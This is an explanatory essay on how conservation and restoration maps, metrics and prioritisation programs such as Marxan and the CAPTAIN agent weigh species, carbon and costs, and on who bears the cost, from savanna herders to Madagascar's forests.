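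In a 2024 study, Kate Parr, an ecologist at the University of Liverpool, and her colleagues compared the area each African country had promised to restore under a programme called AFR100 with the area that maps of natural vegetation show as forest. They found that 70.1 million of the 133.6 million hectares promised were in other ecosystems, mostly savanna and grassland, as The Point reports. Eighteen countries had promised more land than the maps show as forest. Parr blames definitions. In the University of Liverpool's *‘Misguided’ reforestation programmes could threaten vast areas of tropical grasslands* (2024), she says savannas are "misclassified as forest", and so appear to need trees.

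The 70.1 million hectares have been pledged, not yet planted, and a country can restore land without covering it in trees. Parr's team also found that 52% of projects already under way were on savanna or grassland. About half of those were agroforestry, in which farmers add trees to land they already farm, so they may do little harm to herders. But according to the Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *Navigating the Complexity of Forest Landscape Restoration* (2024), almost 60% of the tree-planting projects used non-native species, which can include invasive trees like the mesquite at Kumbhalgarh.

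Gaddi herders move sheep and goats through the mountains of Himachal Pradesh, in the Indian Himalaya. *Plantations and pastoralists*, which draws on interviews with herders, community leaders and officials, finds that decades of tree planting have made the herders' living less secure. Dialogue Earth's *Tree planting pushes out pastoralists in the Himalayas* describes how foresters enclose the land and block the herders' routes, the animals can't eat many of the new trees, and invasive shrubs move in and make the livestock less healthy. Most of this planting came before the 2019 map, so the map did not cause these losses, but a map that marks more pasture as suitable for trees could lead to similar ones.

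Fesenmyer and colleagues estimate that 98 million people live even on the 195 million hectares in their map, and think that much of this land is probably pasture. When they excluded places within an hour's walk of very poor communities, the totals fell to 158 million hectares and 67 million people. They left governments and local people to decide where to plant, because a global map can never fully capture what communities want.

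Conservation plans can also include herders. Conservation International (2026) calculates that better grazing and controlled fires on Africa's savannas, grasslands and shrublands could absorb up to 11 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050, the largest opportunity among the eight kinds of action in its report. If the reference state is a healthy savanna, the cattle can stay, although their owners may have to change where and when the animals graze.

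### England's exchange rate for habitats

Herders lose land when a planner decides that it should become something else. In England, planning rules add a second judgement, because they put a number on each habitat so that a builder can replace one with another. Under the Environment Act 2021, most new developments must increase biodiversity by at least 10%, a rule known as biodiversity net gain. It came into force for large developments in February 2024 and for smaller ones that April. To measure the gain, the government published a statutory biodiversity metric. For a habitat already on the site, its formula is:

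biodiversity units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Area is in hectares. Distinctiveness depends on the type of habitat and is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. A sealed surface such as a car park scores 0, ordinary farm grassland 2, and the rarest habitats 8. Condition is 1 for poor, 2 for moderate and 3 for good. Strategic significance ranges from 1 to 1.15 and is higher for habitats that a local plan has marked as important.

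Consider a 2-hectare field of no special strategic significance. If the surveyor classes it as low-distinctiveness grassland in poor condition, it scores

2 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 4 units

If the surveyor classes it as medium-distinctiveness grassland in moderate condition, it scores

2 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 16 units

With the 10% gain included, the developer must provide 4.4 units in the first case and 17.6 in the second. The better habitat type doubles the score and the better condition doubles it again.

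The two kinds of grassland can be hard to tell apart on borderline sites. A surveyor counts the plant species in sample squares, and finding nine or more characteristic species in a square metre is a reason to consider the higher class. Developers usually pay for the survey and benefit from a low count, though the planning authority can challenge it. A developer might also plough up the flowers before the surveyor arrives. To discourage this, the Act requires the calculation to use a site's earlier condition if someone has degraded the site since 30 January 2020 without planning permission for the work.

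The government chose to score medium-distinctiveness grassland exactly twice as high as low-distinctiveness grassland of the same size and condition. Botanists couldn't have derived that ratio by counting the species in each field. On that ratio alone, 2 hectares of the poorer grassland would balance 1 hectare of the better, but the government's rules don't let a developer who destroys medium-distinctiveness grassland replace it with a larger area of low-distinctiveness grassland. The rules for rarer habitats are stricter.

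The metric's main advantage is that these judgements are public. A farmer, a builder and a botanist can all see that a habitat's distinctiveness score is 2 or 4 and argue for a different one. The definition of damage in a global tree map is much harder to find, because it is implicit in the choice of training sites and input variables.

### Who pays for the units, and who loses the field

If houses cover the whole 2-hectare field, all the required units have to come from elsewhere, and the developer initially pays for them. At an invented price of £30,000 per unit, they would cost £132,000 for the poorer grassland and £528,000 for the better grassland. The developer may try to pay less for the land or charge more for the houses, so part of the cost can fall on the person who sold the field or the people who move in. A farmer elsewhere can earn money by creating the new habitat and promising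 to maintain it for at least 30 years.

The people who used to walk in the field may get nothing from its replacement, because the formula doesn't count how many people visit a habitat or how far they would have to go to find another. It does discourage distant replacements, by counting units in full if the new habitat is in the same local planning area or the same natural landscape region, at three-quarters in a neighbouring one, and at half beyond that. But a planning area can be large, so a meadow 20 kilometres away on private land can count in full and still be no use to a family with no car.

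The score can also rise while the total area of green space shrinks. One hectare of high-distinctiveness grassland in good condition scores 1 × 6 × 3, or 18 units, slightly more than the 17.6 required to replace the 2-hectare field. In practice the developer would need more than 1 hectare, because the metric reduces the score of a new habitat to allow for the difficulty of creating it and the years it takes to mature. Exchanging area for quality is reasonable for wildlife, since a small flower-rich meadow may support more species than a large dull field, but neighbours who wanted somewhere to play football would probably prefer the large field.

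The government has since decided that the calculation is too expensive for some small sites. It consulted on changes in May 2025, and in December 2025 announced an exemption for developments of up to 0.2 hectares. It also proposed exempting some housing on previously developed sites of up to 2.5 hectares, and planned to start applying the rule to major infrastructure projects in 2026. The exemption saves small builders the cost of surveys and units, but it also removes the requirement to replace what grew on those sites. Many small losses can add up, especially in towns where the remaining green space is in small pieces.

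### A frog habitat without frogs

American law has no such exchange rate for endangered species' habitats, but the meaning of "habitat" can still determine what a landowner has to pay. The dusky gopher frog breeds in temporary ponds and spends the rest of its life underground in open pine forest. When the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed it as endangered in 2001, only about 100 adults were known, all at one pond in Mississippi. In 2012 the Service designated several areas as critical habitat, land it considered essential for saving the species. One was about 625 hectares in Louisiana where nobody had seen the frog since 1965.

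The site had five excellent breeding ponds, but it was a timber plantation whose dense trees blocked the light the frog needs. Someone would have had to replace many of them with more open pine forest. The timber company Weyerhaeuser and a family of landowners challenged the designation. Critical habitat does not by itself stop an owner from building, but it can restrict projects that need a federal permit. The Service estimated that the owners might lose up to $33.9 million in development over 20 years.

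The Service was using a reference state that the land could reach with some work, while the owners wanted to judge the land as it stood. In *Weyerhaeuser v. US Fish and Wildlife Service* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that critical habitat must be habitat. The Court did not define "habitat" or decide whether it could include land that needed changes before a frog could live there, and it sent the case back to a lower court. The parties settled in 2019, and the Service gave up the designation.

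In 2020 the government adopted a definition that limited habitat to places that currently or periodically have what a species needs. It withdrew the definition in 2022, partly because it could exclude land that a species would need in future. The owners had a good point that the plantation was unsuitable for frogs. But if only land in suitable condition counts as habitat, very little can be protected for an animal that has lost nearly all its habitat. More data about the ponds could not settle the dispute, since both sides agreed that the ponds were good.

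### A machine-made map of peat

Biologists had visited the Louisiana ponds, but nobody can visit every hectare of a country, so governments are turning to machine learning. In Conservation X Labs' *Webinar Recap* (2025), Hamed Alemohammad, director of the Center for Geospatial Analytics at Clark University, describes the newest systems, called foundation models, which learn general patterns from huge archives of satellite images and then need fewer labelled examples to learn a particular task. They still can't reliably separate similar ecosystems without good local labels. Global maps also regularly confuse shrubs, grass and bare ground in dry regions, a particular problem for savannas. In Murang'a County in Kenya, three leading global maps disagreed so much about where the crops were that local agencies couldn't plan with any of them. Experts then labelled detailed images of the county to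 help train a model, and officials now use the map it produced.

England's peat map shows how such a map can affect people who manage land. Peat is soil made of partly rotted plants. It stores a great deal of carbon while wet and releases it as it dries. In May 2025 Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, published a map of the country's peat, made from field surveys and satellite data using machine learning. It covers the peat's extent and depth, the vegetation on it, and the ditches and gullies that drain it.

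Peat depth matters because it affects whether burning vegetation requires a licence. Gamekeepers burn old heather so that grouse can feed on the new shoots, and some farmers burn rough grass to improve grazing. Since September 2025, anyone burning vegetation on peat more than 30 centimetres deep in England's upland farming areas has needed a licence. The previous limit was 40 centimetres and applied only to certain protected sites. The government said the change would increase the protected area from 222,000 hectares to more than 676,000.

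Even a good depth map will be unreliable near the 30-centimetre limit for deep peat. Suppose it predicts 35 centimetres at some spot, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The chance that the peat is deeper than the limit is then about 60%. An official who wants to protect carbon could reasonably treat the spot as deep peat, and a gamekeeper could reasonably object. Some farmers and moorland managers have complained that the map shows peat where they know there is little or none.

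They have an easier remedy than the coffee growers, because the law depends on the actual depth, which anyone can measure by pushing a rod into the ground. Each measurement takes about a minute, but a large moor may need hundreds, and the manager who wants to burn will probably have to pay for them.

Even with the measurements, people would still disagree about whether to burn. Natural England's reference state for deep peat is a wet bog with plenty of moss, and by that standard regular burning damages it. Many gamekeepers think a healthy moor has heather of different ages, and say that burning small patches removes fuel that could feed a much worse wildfire. Many ecologists want to bring fire back to the savannas, but many want to stop it on English peat, because the bog they hope to restore there formed in wet conditions and seldom burned.

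## How a program chooses which land to protect

Officials can use England's peat map to find deep peat, but if they can't afford to restore every moor, they have to decide which to restore first. Conservation planners often use a prioritisation program for such decisions. The most widely used one, Marxan, looks for the cheapest group of sites that together protect enough of every species.

### The cheapest set of sites

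For each site i, let xᵢ be 1 if the program selects the site and 0 if it does not. Let cᵢ be the cost of the site, rᵢⱼ the amount of species j that lives there, and tⱼ the target for that species. The standard problem is to

minimise Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ

subject to Σᵢ rᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ tⱼ for every species j

The first line adds up the costs of the selected sites. The second requires those sites to contain at least the target amount of each species.

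Suppose there are four sites and three species, A, B and C, and each species must occur in at least one protected site. Villagers graze animals and gather firewood and wild food on the land but don't own it, so its price doesn't include what they would lose if it were protected.

| Site | Species | Land price | Value of grazing and gathering | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 30 | 60 | 90 |
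| 2 | C | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | A | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 4 | B, C | 40 | 10 | 50 |

No single site has all three species, and only three pairs of sites do. Adding a third site to any of these pairs would only raise the cost.

| Sites selected | Total land price | Total full cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 50 | 140 |
| 1 and 4 | 70 | 140 |
| 3 and 4 | 80 | 95 |

A program given only land prices selects sites 1 and 2, which cost 50. If planners include grazing and gathering in the costs, it selects sites 3 and 4, which cost 95, compared with 140 for sites 1 and 2. Both plans fully meet the same species goal.

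The second plan costs the conservation agency 30 more for land (80 instead of 50) but cuts the villagers' losses by 75 (from 90 to 15). The agency could prefer this plan even if it cared less about the villagers' losses than about its own budget. If it counts each unit of their loss as w units of its own money, the first plan costs 50 + 90w and the second, which protects sites 3 and 4, costs 80 + 15w. The second is therefore cheaper whenever w is above 0.4. A program that uses only land prices in effect sets w to zero, even if nobody involved thinks the villagers' losses are worth nothing.

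If the agency had to compensate everyone in full, it would choose sites 3 and 4 to save its own money. But someone would first have to estimate the value of the grazing and gathering, which is much harder than looking up the price of land. Some losses may have no sensible price, such as when a family loses a grove it holds sacred.

### What Marxan adds

Four sites allow only 16 selections, so anyone can check them all. A study of Madagascar's trees divided the country into 22,394 sites, and the number of possible selections there has more than 6,700 digits. Marxan searches by simulated annealing. It starts with a selection, adds or drops a site at random, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early in the search it also accepts some changes that worsen the score, which helps it escape selections that no single change can improve.

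The result is usually good, but Marxan can't prove that it is the best. *Global priority areas for ecosystem restoration* (Strassburg, Iribarrem and colleagues, 2020) used linear programming, which finds an exact optimum, and cited a case in which a search method did at least 30% worse. But an exact method can't correct for missing costs. Given only land prices, it would still select sites 1 and 2 in the example, and once all costs are counted, that plan is 47% more expensive than necessary.

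Marxan also adds two terms to the total cost and tries to make the whole score as low as possible:

score = cost of sites + b × boundary length + penalties for missed targets

The boundary term favours compact reserves, which are easier to guard and have less land near a disturbed edge. Planners choose its multiplier, b. Suppose each site is a square kilometre, sites 1 and 2 lie apart, and sites 3 and 4 share a side. The outer boundary is then 8 kilometres for the first pair and 6 for the second. Using land prices alone and a b of 20, sites 1 and 2 score 50 + 160, or 210, while sites 3 and 4 score 80 + 120, or 200. The program therefore chooses sites 3 and 4, whose land costs 30 more but whose boundary is 2 kilometres shorter. A compact reserve may take all of one village's pasture, while scattered reserves would take a little from several villages. The boundary term does not account for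 how this loss is shared.

The penalties let Marxan miss a target if meeting it would cost too much. Planners set a factor for each species that raises or lowers the penalty for missing its target. In the example, site 1 alone protects A and B for 30. If the penalty for missing C is 15, the score is 45, which is better than the 50 it would cost to protect all three, so the program leaves C's target unmet. If the penalty is above 20, the program selects site 2 as well. The penalty is therefore, in effect, the most the planners will pay to protect a species.

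Planners also choose which species to count, and the choice often depends on which species have already been mapped. Strassburg and colleagues counted 20,319 species of mammals, birds and amphibians because these were the vertebrate classes with adequate data for every species. Such a plan would not count a medicinal plant that villagers rely on, though it might protect the plant if it grew where the animals lived. Setting targets is a judgement too. Protecting 10% of each species' range could be plenty for a common tree but too little for a rare one.

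Finally, they choose whose costs to enter. They might use the price of land, the profits that farmers would lose, or a substitute such as how heavily people already use a place. The price of land reflects a landowner's loss and lost profits reflect a commercial farmer's, but quite possibly none of the three measures reflects a gatherer's.

### Training an agent to place reserves

Marxan normally makes its whole plan at once from a single survey. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) describes a program called CAPTAIN that can add reserves one at a time as conditions change. The researchers built it and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards. In *We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation* (2024), Silvestro, a biologist, compares the training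 to a video game whose player tries to save as many species as possible.

The game takes place on a grid of simulated land. Individual plants or animals reproduce, spread and die there, and human disturbance and climate change make them more likely to die. The player, or agent, works as follows:

- **What it observes:** for each block of 25 cells, the agent receives figures such as the number of species not yet protected elsewhere, the number of rare species, and the cost of the block compared with the money left. Nobody tells it how sensitive each species is to disturbance, but with repeated surveys it can learn this from changes in their numbers.
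- **What it does:** at each step it can protect one block, if the budget allows. Disturbance in the block immediately drops to a low level and stays there.
- **What it earns:** the reward is the total value of the species that survive to the end. If all species have the same value, the agent learns to prevent as many extinctions as it can.

A small neural network turns the figures for each block into a probability of choosing it. The training program makes random changes to the network's internal numbers, plays a complete game with each altered version, and shifts the numbers towards the versions that earned more.

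With a full survey at every step, the trained agent protected on average 26% more species than random protection did, over 250 simulations. Regular surveys of the quality that volunteers might provide did almost as well, at 24.9%. A single full survey at the start gave only 20%, because its information went out of date.

Changing the reward made a bigger difference. When Silvestro and colleagues rewarded the agent for saving commercially valuable species, such as those with expensive timber, it reduced species losses by only 10.9% compared with random protection. When they rewarded it for the area protected, it bought the cheapest land and protected 27.6% more cells than random protection, but lost 13.6% more species. Governments often state their conservation goals as a percentage of land, and this result suggests that pursuing such a target could increase species losses.

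### CAPTAIN against Marxan

The team then compared CAPTAIN with Marxan in the simulations. When both programs had to spend the whole budget at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64% of cases and prevented on average 9.2% more species loss. When both could add one block at a time, CAPTAIN did better in 77.2% of cases, and average species loss was 18.5% lower.

The team also tried both programs on the real distribution of 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar. The goal was to protect at least 10% of every species' range, with a budget for at most 10% of the country's 22,394 sites. They ran the test 50 times, each time with a different guess about which trees had survived in disturbed places. CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68% of the runs, while Marxan did so in 2% at most. CAPTAIN's plans protected a median of 22% of a species' range, compared with 14% for Marxan's.

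CAPTAIN had some advantages in these tests. It had trained in the same kind of simulated world used in the first comparison. Marxan's usual task is to meet fixed targets at the lowest cost, so the team had to add a penalty to keep it within a budget. The Madagascar result is more impressive, because CAPTAIN had never trained on the island's data. But that problem involved only one survey and one round of spending, so an exact method would have been a tougher benchmark than Marxan.

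Neither program had data on what people in Madagascar would lose. Following an earlier study, the team made the cost of protecting a site proportional to how much people had disturbed it. The team also assumed that sensitive trees were more likely to have vanished from disturbed sites, so disturbance counted twice. Both assumptions make a program less likely to choose heavily used land, which probably spares many farmers and towns. But a family that gathers food and medicine in a forest without changing it much would add almost nothing to the site's cost. In the four-site example, such a family might be among the villagers who lose 60 at site 1.

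CAPTAIN's simulation represents human activity as disturbance, which kills wildlife and stops when the agent protects a block. In a real forest, the disturbance stops only if people stop logging, farming or grazing there. Bocchi (2024) argues in *Metrics in biodiversity conservation and the value-free ideal* that traditional conservation measures often assume that a landscape without people is desirable. That assumption isn't explicit in the simulation, but the agent has no reason to prefer a reserve where people can stay.

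Planners can include other costs in CAPTAIN. Horn, Silvestro and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying valuable forest habitats for conservation in north-western Germany using AI*, used it to find the most valuable 30% of forest sites in North Rhine-Westphalia. They modelled the habitats of ten forest bird species from 2016 to 2024, then ran the program with and without opportunity costs, meaning what someone gives up when land can no longer be used as before. The plans that included these costs protected the most endangered birds about as well as those that ignored them. As in the four-site example, a plan that counted more of the costs could still meet the species goal. A study of ten bird species in one German state can't show how often this happens. An owner's lost timber income is also only one of the possible costs of a forest reserve.

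The data can also favour some places over others. In *Integrating Open-Source Data and Advanced Machine Learning for Forest Conservation Prioritisation* (2026), Horn and colleagues describe using volunteers' sightings as evidence of where species live. Volunteers tend to go to places that are easy to reach, so a remote wood may seem to have fewer birds than it does unless the model corrects for this. *Promoting equity in the use of algorithms* raises a similar concern about the high seas, where gaps in the data could lead programs to make unfair recommendations.

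Silvestro says that questions about the cultural value of land and the fair distribution of resources are for people to settle, not software. That is sensible advice for anyone using a finished plan. But the plan depends on costs and rewards that somebody chose before the program ran, and in choosing them that person had already answered some of those questions.

### Four views of what conservation is for

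People who all want to protect nature may still choose very different land. Cunningham, Crick and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling diverse viewpoints within systematic conservation planning*, compared four conservation viewpoints across Great Britain. They used a program called Zonation, which ranks every part of a region from most to least important. For each 10-kilometre square, they gave it data on 445 priority species and on carbon, farmland, recreation, flood control, pollination, wilderness and scenery. They weighted these features differently to suit each viewpoint.

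The table shows where each viewpoint's most important squares were and how much of an average species' range the top 17% of land covered.

| Viewpoint | What it values most | Main locations | Average share of species' range covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Species and wilderness | North-west Scotland and scattered parts of southern England | 40.3% |
| New conservation | Species together with economic and social benefits | Scotland, northern English uplands and land near London | 17.9% |
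| International market | Species, carbon, pollination and avoiding good farmland | Scotland and the uplands of Wales and northern England | 8.6% |
| Local social | Recreation, flood control and scenery, with less weight on species | Land near English cities and in northern England | 25.9% |

The market viewpoint gave wildlife twice as much weight as the local social viewpoint did, yet its plan covered only a third as much of the average species' range. Part of the reason is probably that Zonation had to divide wildlife's weight among 445 species, while carbon kept its full weight as a single item. The market viewpoint's emphasis on carbon and farmland also shifted its reserves into the uplands. A reader who saw only the weights could easily have guessed that the market plan covered more of the species' ranges, so planners need to publish the resulting maps and coverage figures as well.

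Cunningham and colleagues tried two ways of combining the viewpoints into one plan. The simpler one, which they call inclusive, adds up the four ranks each square received, so several similar viewpoints can outweigh an unusual one. Suppose an upland square scores 90 points under each of three similar viewpoints and 10 under the fourth, while a park near a city scores 30 under each of the three and 100 under the fourth. The upland wins by 280 to 190. If the three similar viewpoints counted as one, the park would win by 130 to 100.

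Their second method, called pluralist, uses statistics to find how much the viewpoints overlap and gives more influence to the distinctive ones. To compare the methods, the team measured how much of each benefit a plan covered, as a percentage of the most that any plan of the same size could cover. With 17% of the land, the inclusive plan averaged 60.0% and the pluralist plan 59.0%. For the benefit that each plan served worst, the inclusive plan reached 27.6% and the pluralist plan 42.3%. The pluralist plan therefore did slightly worse on average but much better for whoever cared most about the neglected benefit. Much of the difference came from recreation near cities.

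One plan can evidently serve several viewpoints fairly well, but it serves each less well than a plan made for that viewpoint alone. Species coverage, for instance, was 28.8% under the pluralist plan and 40.3% under the traditional plan. Cunningham and colleagues invented the four sets of weights and call them caricatures, so the figures don't measure what British people want. The pluralist method also gives a distinctive viewpoint extra influence however few people hold it. A supporter of majority voting could object to that, while someone from a neglected minority might see it as the method's main advantage. All four viewpoints belong to conservationists, and none represents a hill farmer who wants to keep grazing sheep, although two of the plans try to avoid valuable farmland.

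### A map of where to restore the world

Strassburg and colleagues mapped global priorities for restoring the 2,870 million hectares that people had converted to crops or pasture. They divided the Earth's land into squares about 5 kilometres across, and their program searched for places where restoring the original ecosystem would prevent the most extinctions and store the most carbon at the lowest cost. The program used data on whether land had been forest, grassland, shrubland, wetland or desert, so it did not recommend planting trees on former grassland. They calculated that restoring the highest-priority 15% of this land could avoid 60% of expected extinctions and absorb 299 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to 30% of the increase in the atmosphere since the Industrial Revolution.

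Their costs were the future profit that farmers would give up and the cost of the restoration work, which they estimated from a Brazilian study and adjusted for each country. Including these costs made the plan 27% cheaper than one based only on wildlife and carbon, and it still achieved 91% of the greatest possible benefit for wildlife and 82% of that for the climate. A plan that considered only cost was far cheaper but achieved 34% of the greatest possible benefit for wildlife and 39% of that for the climate.

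They also tested rules that would spread the restoration more evenly:

| Where restoration takes place | Benefit for wildlife | Benefit for climate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of converted land in every country | 28% lower | 29% lower | 52% higher |
| 15% of converted land in every 5-kilometre square | 67% lower | 49% lower | 92% higher |

These comparisons are with the plan that could choose land anywhere in the world. They are useful to anyone who thinks every country should do its share, because they show how much protection for species and carbon such a rule would give up. But an equal percentage isn't necessarily fair, because losing 15% of farmland could be a minor inconvenience in one country and cause hunger in another.

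Another set of plans restored only land that farmers could spare by growing more food elsewhere in the same country. These plans did much better, coming within 3% of the benefits and costs of the unrestricted plan. In *Pinpointing high impact areas for ecosystem restoration* (2020), a press release from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, co-author Piero Visconti said that the approach could work with "negligible impacts on food production". The plans assume, however, that farmers close three-quarters of the gap between their present yields and what rain-fed land could produce. Even if a country's total harvest stays the same, the farmer who gives up a field may not be the one whose harvest grows.

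### Why poor farmers' land can look cheap

Fleischman, Coleman and colleagues argued in *Restoration prioritization must be informed by marginalized people* (2022) that policymakers should not use the map in its existing form. Their main example was the Indian state of Kerala, because the map marks most of it as a priority. Kerala has 33 million people and is known for its agroforestry, which already supports wildlife and stores carbon. Forrest Fleischman, who studies forest policy at the University of Minnesota and had lived in Kerala, told Mongabay that the map was plainly wrong about the state (*Who decides on priorities for ecosystem restoration*, 2022).

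Part of the objection is that Strassburg and colleagues based the cost of lost farming on the commercial value of crops and livestock. Suppose two neighbouring districts each feed the same number of families. Farmers in one sell crops for a profit of 100, while those in the other eat most of what they grow and make a profit of 20. A program that counts only profits will rate the second district a fifth as expensive to restore, although its people may have nothing else to live on. Poor farmers often cannot afford to raise their yields, and many have no secure title to their land, which would make it harder for them to resist losing it. Fleischman and colleagues add that moving people would itself have large costs, and that past attempts to compensate people displaced by conservation have often failed.

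*Recognizing the equity implications of restoration priority maps* (Schultz, Brockington and colleagues, 2022) measured where the burden of restoration would fall. About 85% of the top-priority squares were in the tropics. If the world followed the map to restore 15% of converted land, the Philippines would have to restore 96.7% of its farmland and Indonesia 82.5%, compared with 0.1% in the United States. Countries with more priority land tended to be poorer and more unequal, with less food available. Within tropical countries, the squares that were darkest at night, a rough sign of poverty, were about 15 percentage points more likely to be priorities than the brightest.

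Undervaluing poor people's farms probably explains only part of this pattern. Tropical forests and wetlands contain many species and much carbon, so they would rank high even if the cost estimates were perfect. When Strassburg and colleagues ran their program using only cost, its selections shifted towards deserts and grasslands. Better cost estimates might change which tropical farms the program selects without moving most of the restoration out of the tropics. To move most of it elsewhere, planners would have to decide that sparing poor countries was worth some loss of wildlife and carbon.

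Researchers also disagree about how much carbon farmland already stores. Strassburg and colleagues assumed 6 tonnes per hectare for all converted land, but Jonathan Doelman, a land-use researcher in the Netherlands, pointed to farms with trees in Indonesia that held between 37 and more than 100. If a natural forest there stored 150 tonnes per hectare, replacing a farm that holds 6 would gain 144 tonnes, but replacing one that holds 70 would gain only 80. Strassburg's team repeated the analysis with 40 tonnes for land that mixes crops and natural vegetation. According to Mongabay, they found that the total stayed within their original margin of error. That may settle the question for the global total, but not for a district where many farms have trees.

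Strassburg and colleagues said in the original paper that they did not consider social equity or land tenure, and that local decision-makers should deal with both. Replying to the critics, they called the maps a starting point that was not meant to guide local restoration directly. Fleischman and colleagues answer that local people would then have to argue against priorities that powerful outsiders had already set. Strassburg and colleagues also wrote in the original paper that the method was already helping governments to explore targets and Brazil to plan restoration, which makes it harder to dismiss the maps as an academic exercise. In one Brazilian region, planners had added creating jobs for poor people as a goal, which shows that the method can include some of what the critics found missing.

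### Whether global priority maps are worth making

Wyborn and Evans (2021), in *Conservation needs to break free from global priority mapping*, object to mapping conservation priorities for the entire world. They found more than 150 papers published since 2000 that mapped or analysed these priorities. They accept that early maps raised money and drew attention to threatened places. But most conservation decisions are national or local, and few national plans for climate or biodiversity use maps at all. They think global maps leave out local knowledge that doesn't fit into a data layer, and make choices by scientists at Western institutions look like neutral facts. They also believe that journals and funders reward global maps at the expense of more useful local research.

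If governments seldom use the maps, the maps can't often be the reason that people lose their land, though even a map that few governments consult could do harm if one large investor followed it. The complaint that the maps crowd out local research doesn't depend on governments using them, but it needs evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to local studies. Wyborn and Evans call for more research on how people use the maps, which seems right.

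In *Conservation needs to integrate knowledge across scales*, Chaplin-Kramer, Brauman and colleagues (2022) reply that choosing between local and global knowledge is a "false dichotomy". They agree that effective and fair conservation needs local roots, but want planners to use information at every scale. Villagers can tell planners which pasture they can't do without, but may not know that a frog on that pasture lives nowhere else.

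Planners also defend prioritisation because it is open to inspection. In *Setting conservation priorities in multi-actor systems*, O'Bryan, Rhodes and colleagues (2023) list its usual advantages as letting other people see how a plan was made, repeat the calculation and later check the results. The criticism of the global restoration map supports this argument. Schultz and colleagues could calculate the Philippines' share because the map's makers had published their method and results, and could not have done so if officials had chosen the same land in private meetings.

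Choosing land without a program also disadvantages particular people. Silvestro and colleagues warn that governments tend to create reserves on land that nobody wants for farming or industry, which avoids conflict but may do little for wildlife. O'Bryan and colleagues cite a study which found that in the 1990s most US federal spending on threatened species went to 10 of the 554 officially listed, and that these were less threatened than many species that received little. In Britain, Cunningham and colleagues found almost no correlation between existing protected areas and the places that the local social viewpoint ranked highest. People who want nature near their homes have therefore done poorly even without a formula that ignored them.

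A program's plan can still go wrong when other organisations are also protecting land. O'Bryan and colleagues point out that Marxan and Zonation don't account for what others will decide to protect. In the four-site example, suppose a charity is about to buy site 4, which has species B and C. The agency then needs to protect only species A, and going by land prices it should buy site 1 for 30. If it doesn't know about the charity, it will buy sites 1 and 2 for 50, and the villagers at site 2 will lose their grazing for a species the charity was going to protect anyway.

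Inspection helps those villagers only if they learn about the plan while the agency can still change it. The agency could show them the result with and without the value of their grazing, and ask whether the figure of 30 is close to right. Fleischman and colleagues would have the agency start earlier, by asking people what they want from the land before anyone sets the goals.

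## Who bears the cost of protected and restored land

Studies of global conservation plans often count the people who live on the chosen land, because an agency has to know that villagers are there before it can ask what their grazing is worth. The totals run to hundreds of millions, but they don't measure how many people a plan would harm. They include people who may be unaffected, such as a shopkeeper inside a new reserve, and people who may earn more, such as a farmer who gives up a field to work as a guide. They also leave out people who live elsewhere but depend on the land, such as a herder two days' walk away who loses the only pasture that stays green in the dry season.

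### How many people live on priority land

Some conservationists want to protect half of the Earth's land, a proposal known as Half Earth. Schleicher, Zaehringer and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting half the planet could directly affect over one billion people*, estimated how many people live on the land it would require. They divided the world into ecoregions, each with its own typical species and habitats, and into squares about 5 kilometres across. In each ecoregion, they counted existing protected areas towards the half, then added squares, starting with those with the lowest human footprint, until they had covered half of the ecoregion. The human footprint is an index of population, farmland, buildings and roads. They then used a 2017 population map to add up the people living in the selected squares.

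About 247 million people already lived in protected areas, and another 760 million lived on the land that the plan to protect half of every ecoregion would add. In some ecoregions, so little natural habitat remains that protecting half is unrealistic. When Schleicher and colleagues counted only the ecoregions where it seemed feasible, the number of people on added land fell to 170 million. The 590 million difference comes from a judgement about whether every ecoregion needs the same protection.

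Schleicher and colleagues call their estimate conservative because it favours lightly used land and leaves out people outside the boundaries who would lose access. But it could also be too high as a count of people who would lose something, because the land added in the larger version includes parts of London and the effects on residents depend on what a protected area allows. Vynne, Cajune and colleagues replied in *Preserving nature does not require human displacement* on behalf of the Global Deal for Nature, a plan to protect 30% of the Earth by 2030 and 50% by 2050. The claim in their title is compatible with the original figures, since Schleicher and colleagues counted residents and did not predict evictions.

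In *The minimum land area requiring conservation attention to safeguard biodiversity*, Allan, Possingham and colleagues (2022) estimated how much land wildlife needs by combining important wildlife sites, ecosystems that are still intact and the best places to represent each species and ecoregion. The total was at least 64 million square kilometres, or 44% of the world's land, where more than 1.8 billion people live. This area is smaller than Half Earth's but has nearly twice as many people, probably because Schleicher and colleagues chose the least used land first.

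"Conservation attention" can mean anything from a protected area to a land-use policy, so not all of the 1.8 billion people would have to stop farming. But Mongabay's *Latest plan for the planet calls for protecting 44% of land* (2022) notes that local communities would lose a great deal where governments set farmland aside. Allan and colleagues accept that a fair plan will often have to conserve less.

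In a study of tropical forest restoration, James Erbaugh of Dartmouth College and his colleagues found that 294.5 million people live on land that recently had trees and could have them again, according to the University of Michigan's *Global forest restoration and the importance of empowering local communities* (2020). They also estimated that about a billion people live within 5 miles of land forecast to become suitable for restoration over the next 30 years with a carbon-tax incentive of about $20 per ton of carbon dioxide.

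| Land counted | People living there |
|---|---|
| Existing protected areas | 247 million |
| Land added to protect half of every ecoregion | 760 million |
| Land added only where protecting half is feasible | 170 million |
| Land needing "conservation attention" | more than 1.8 billion |
| Tropical land with potential for forest restoration | 294.5 million |
| Within 5 miles of land suitable for forest under a carbon price | about 1 billion |

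The places overlap, so the rows can't be added together.

Erbaugh and colleagues see their count partly as a measure of opportunity, arguing that restoration could do the most good in parts of poor countries that are dark at night and where forests would absorb a lot of carbon. Schultz and colleagues found that places in the tropics that are dark at night were more likely to be priorities on the global restoration map by Strassburg and colleagues, and saw a risk that the losses would fall on the people least able to bear them. They also found that the most crowded squares in a typical tropical country were about 10 percentage points more likely to be priorities than the emptiest.

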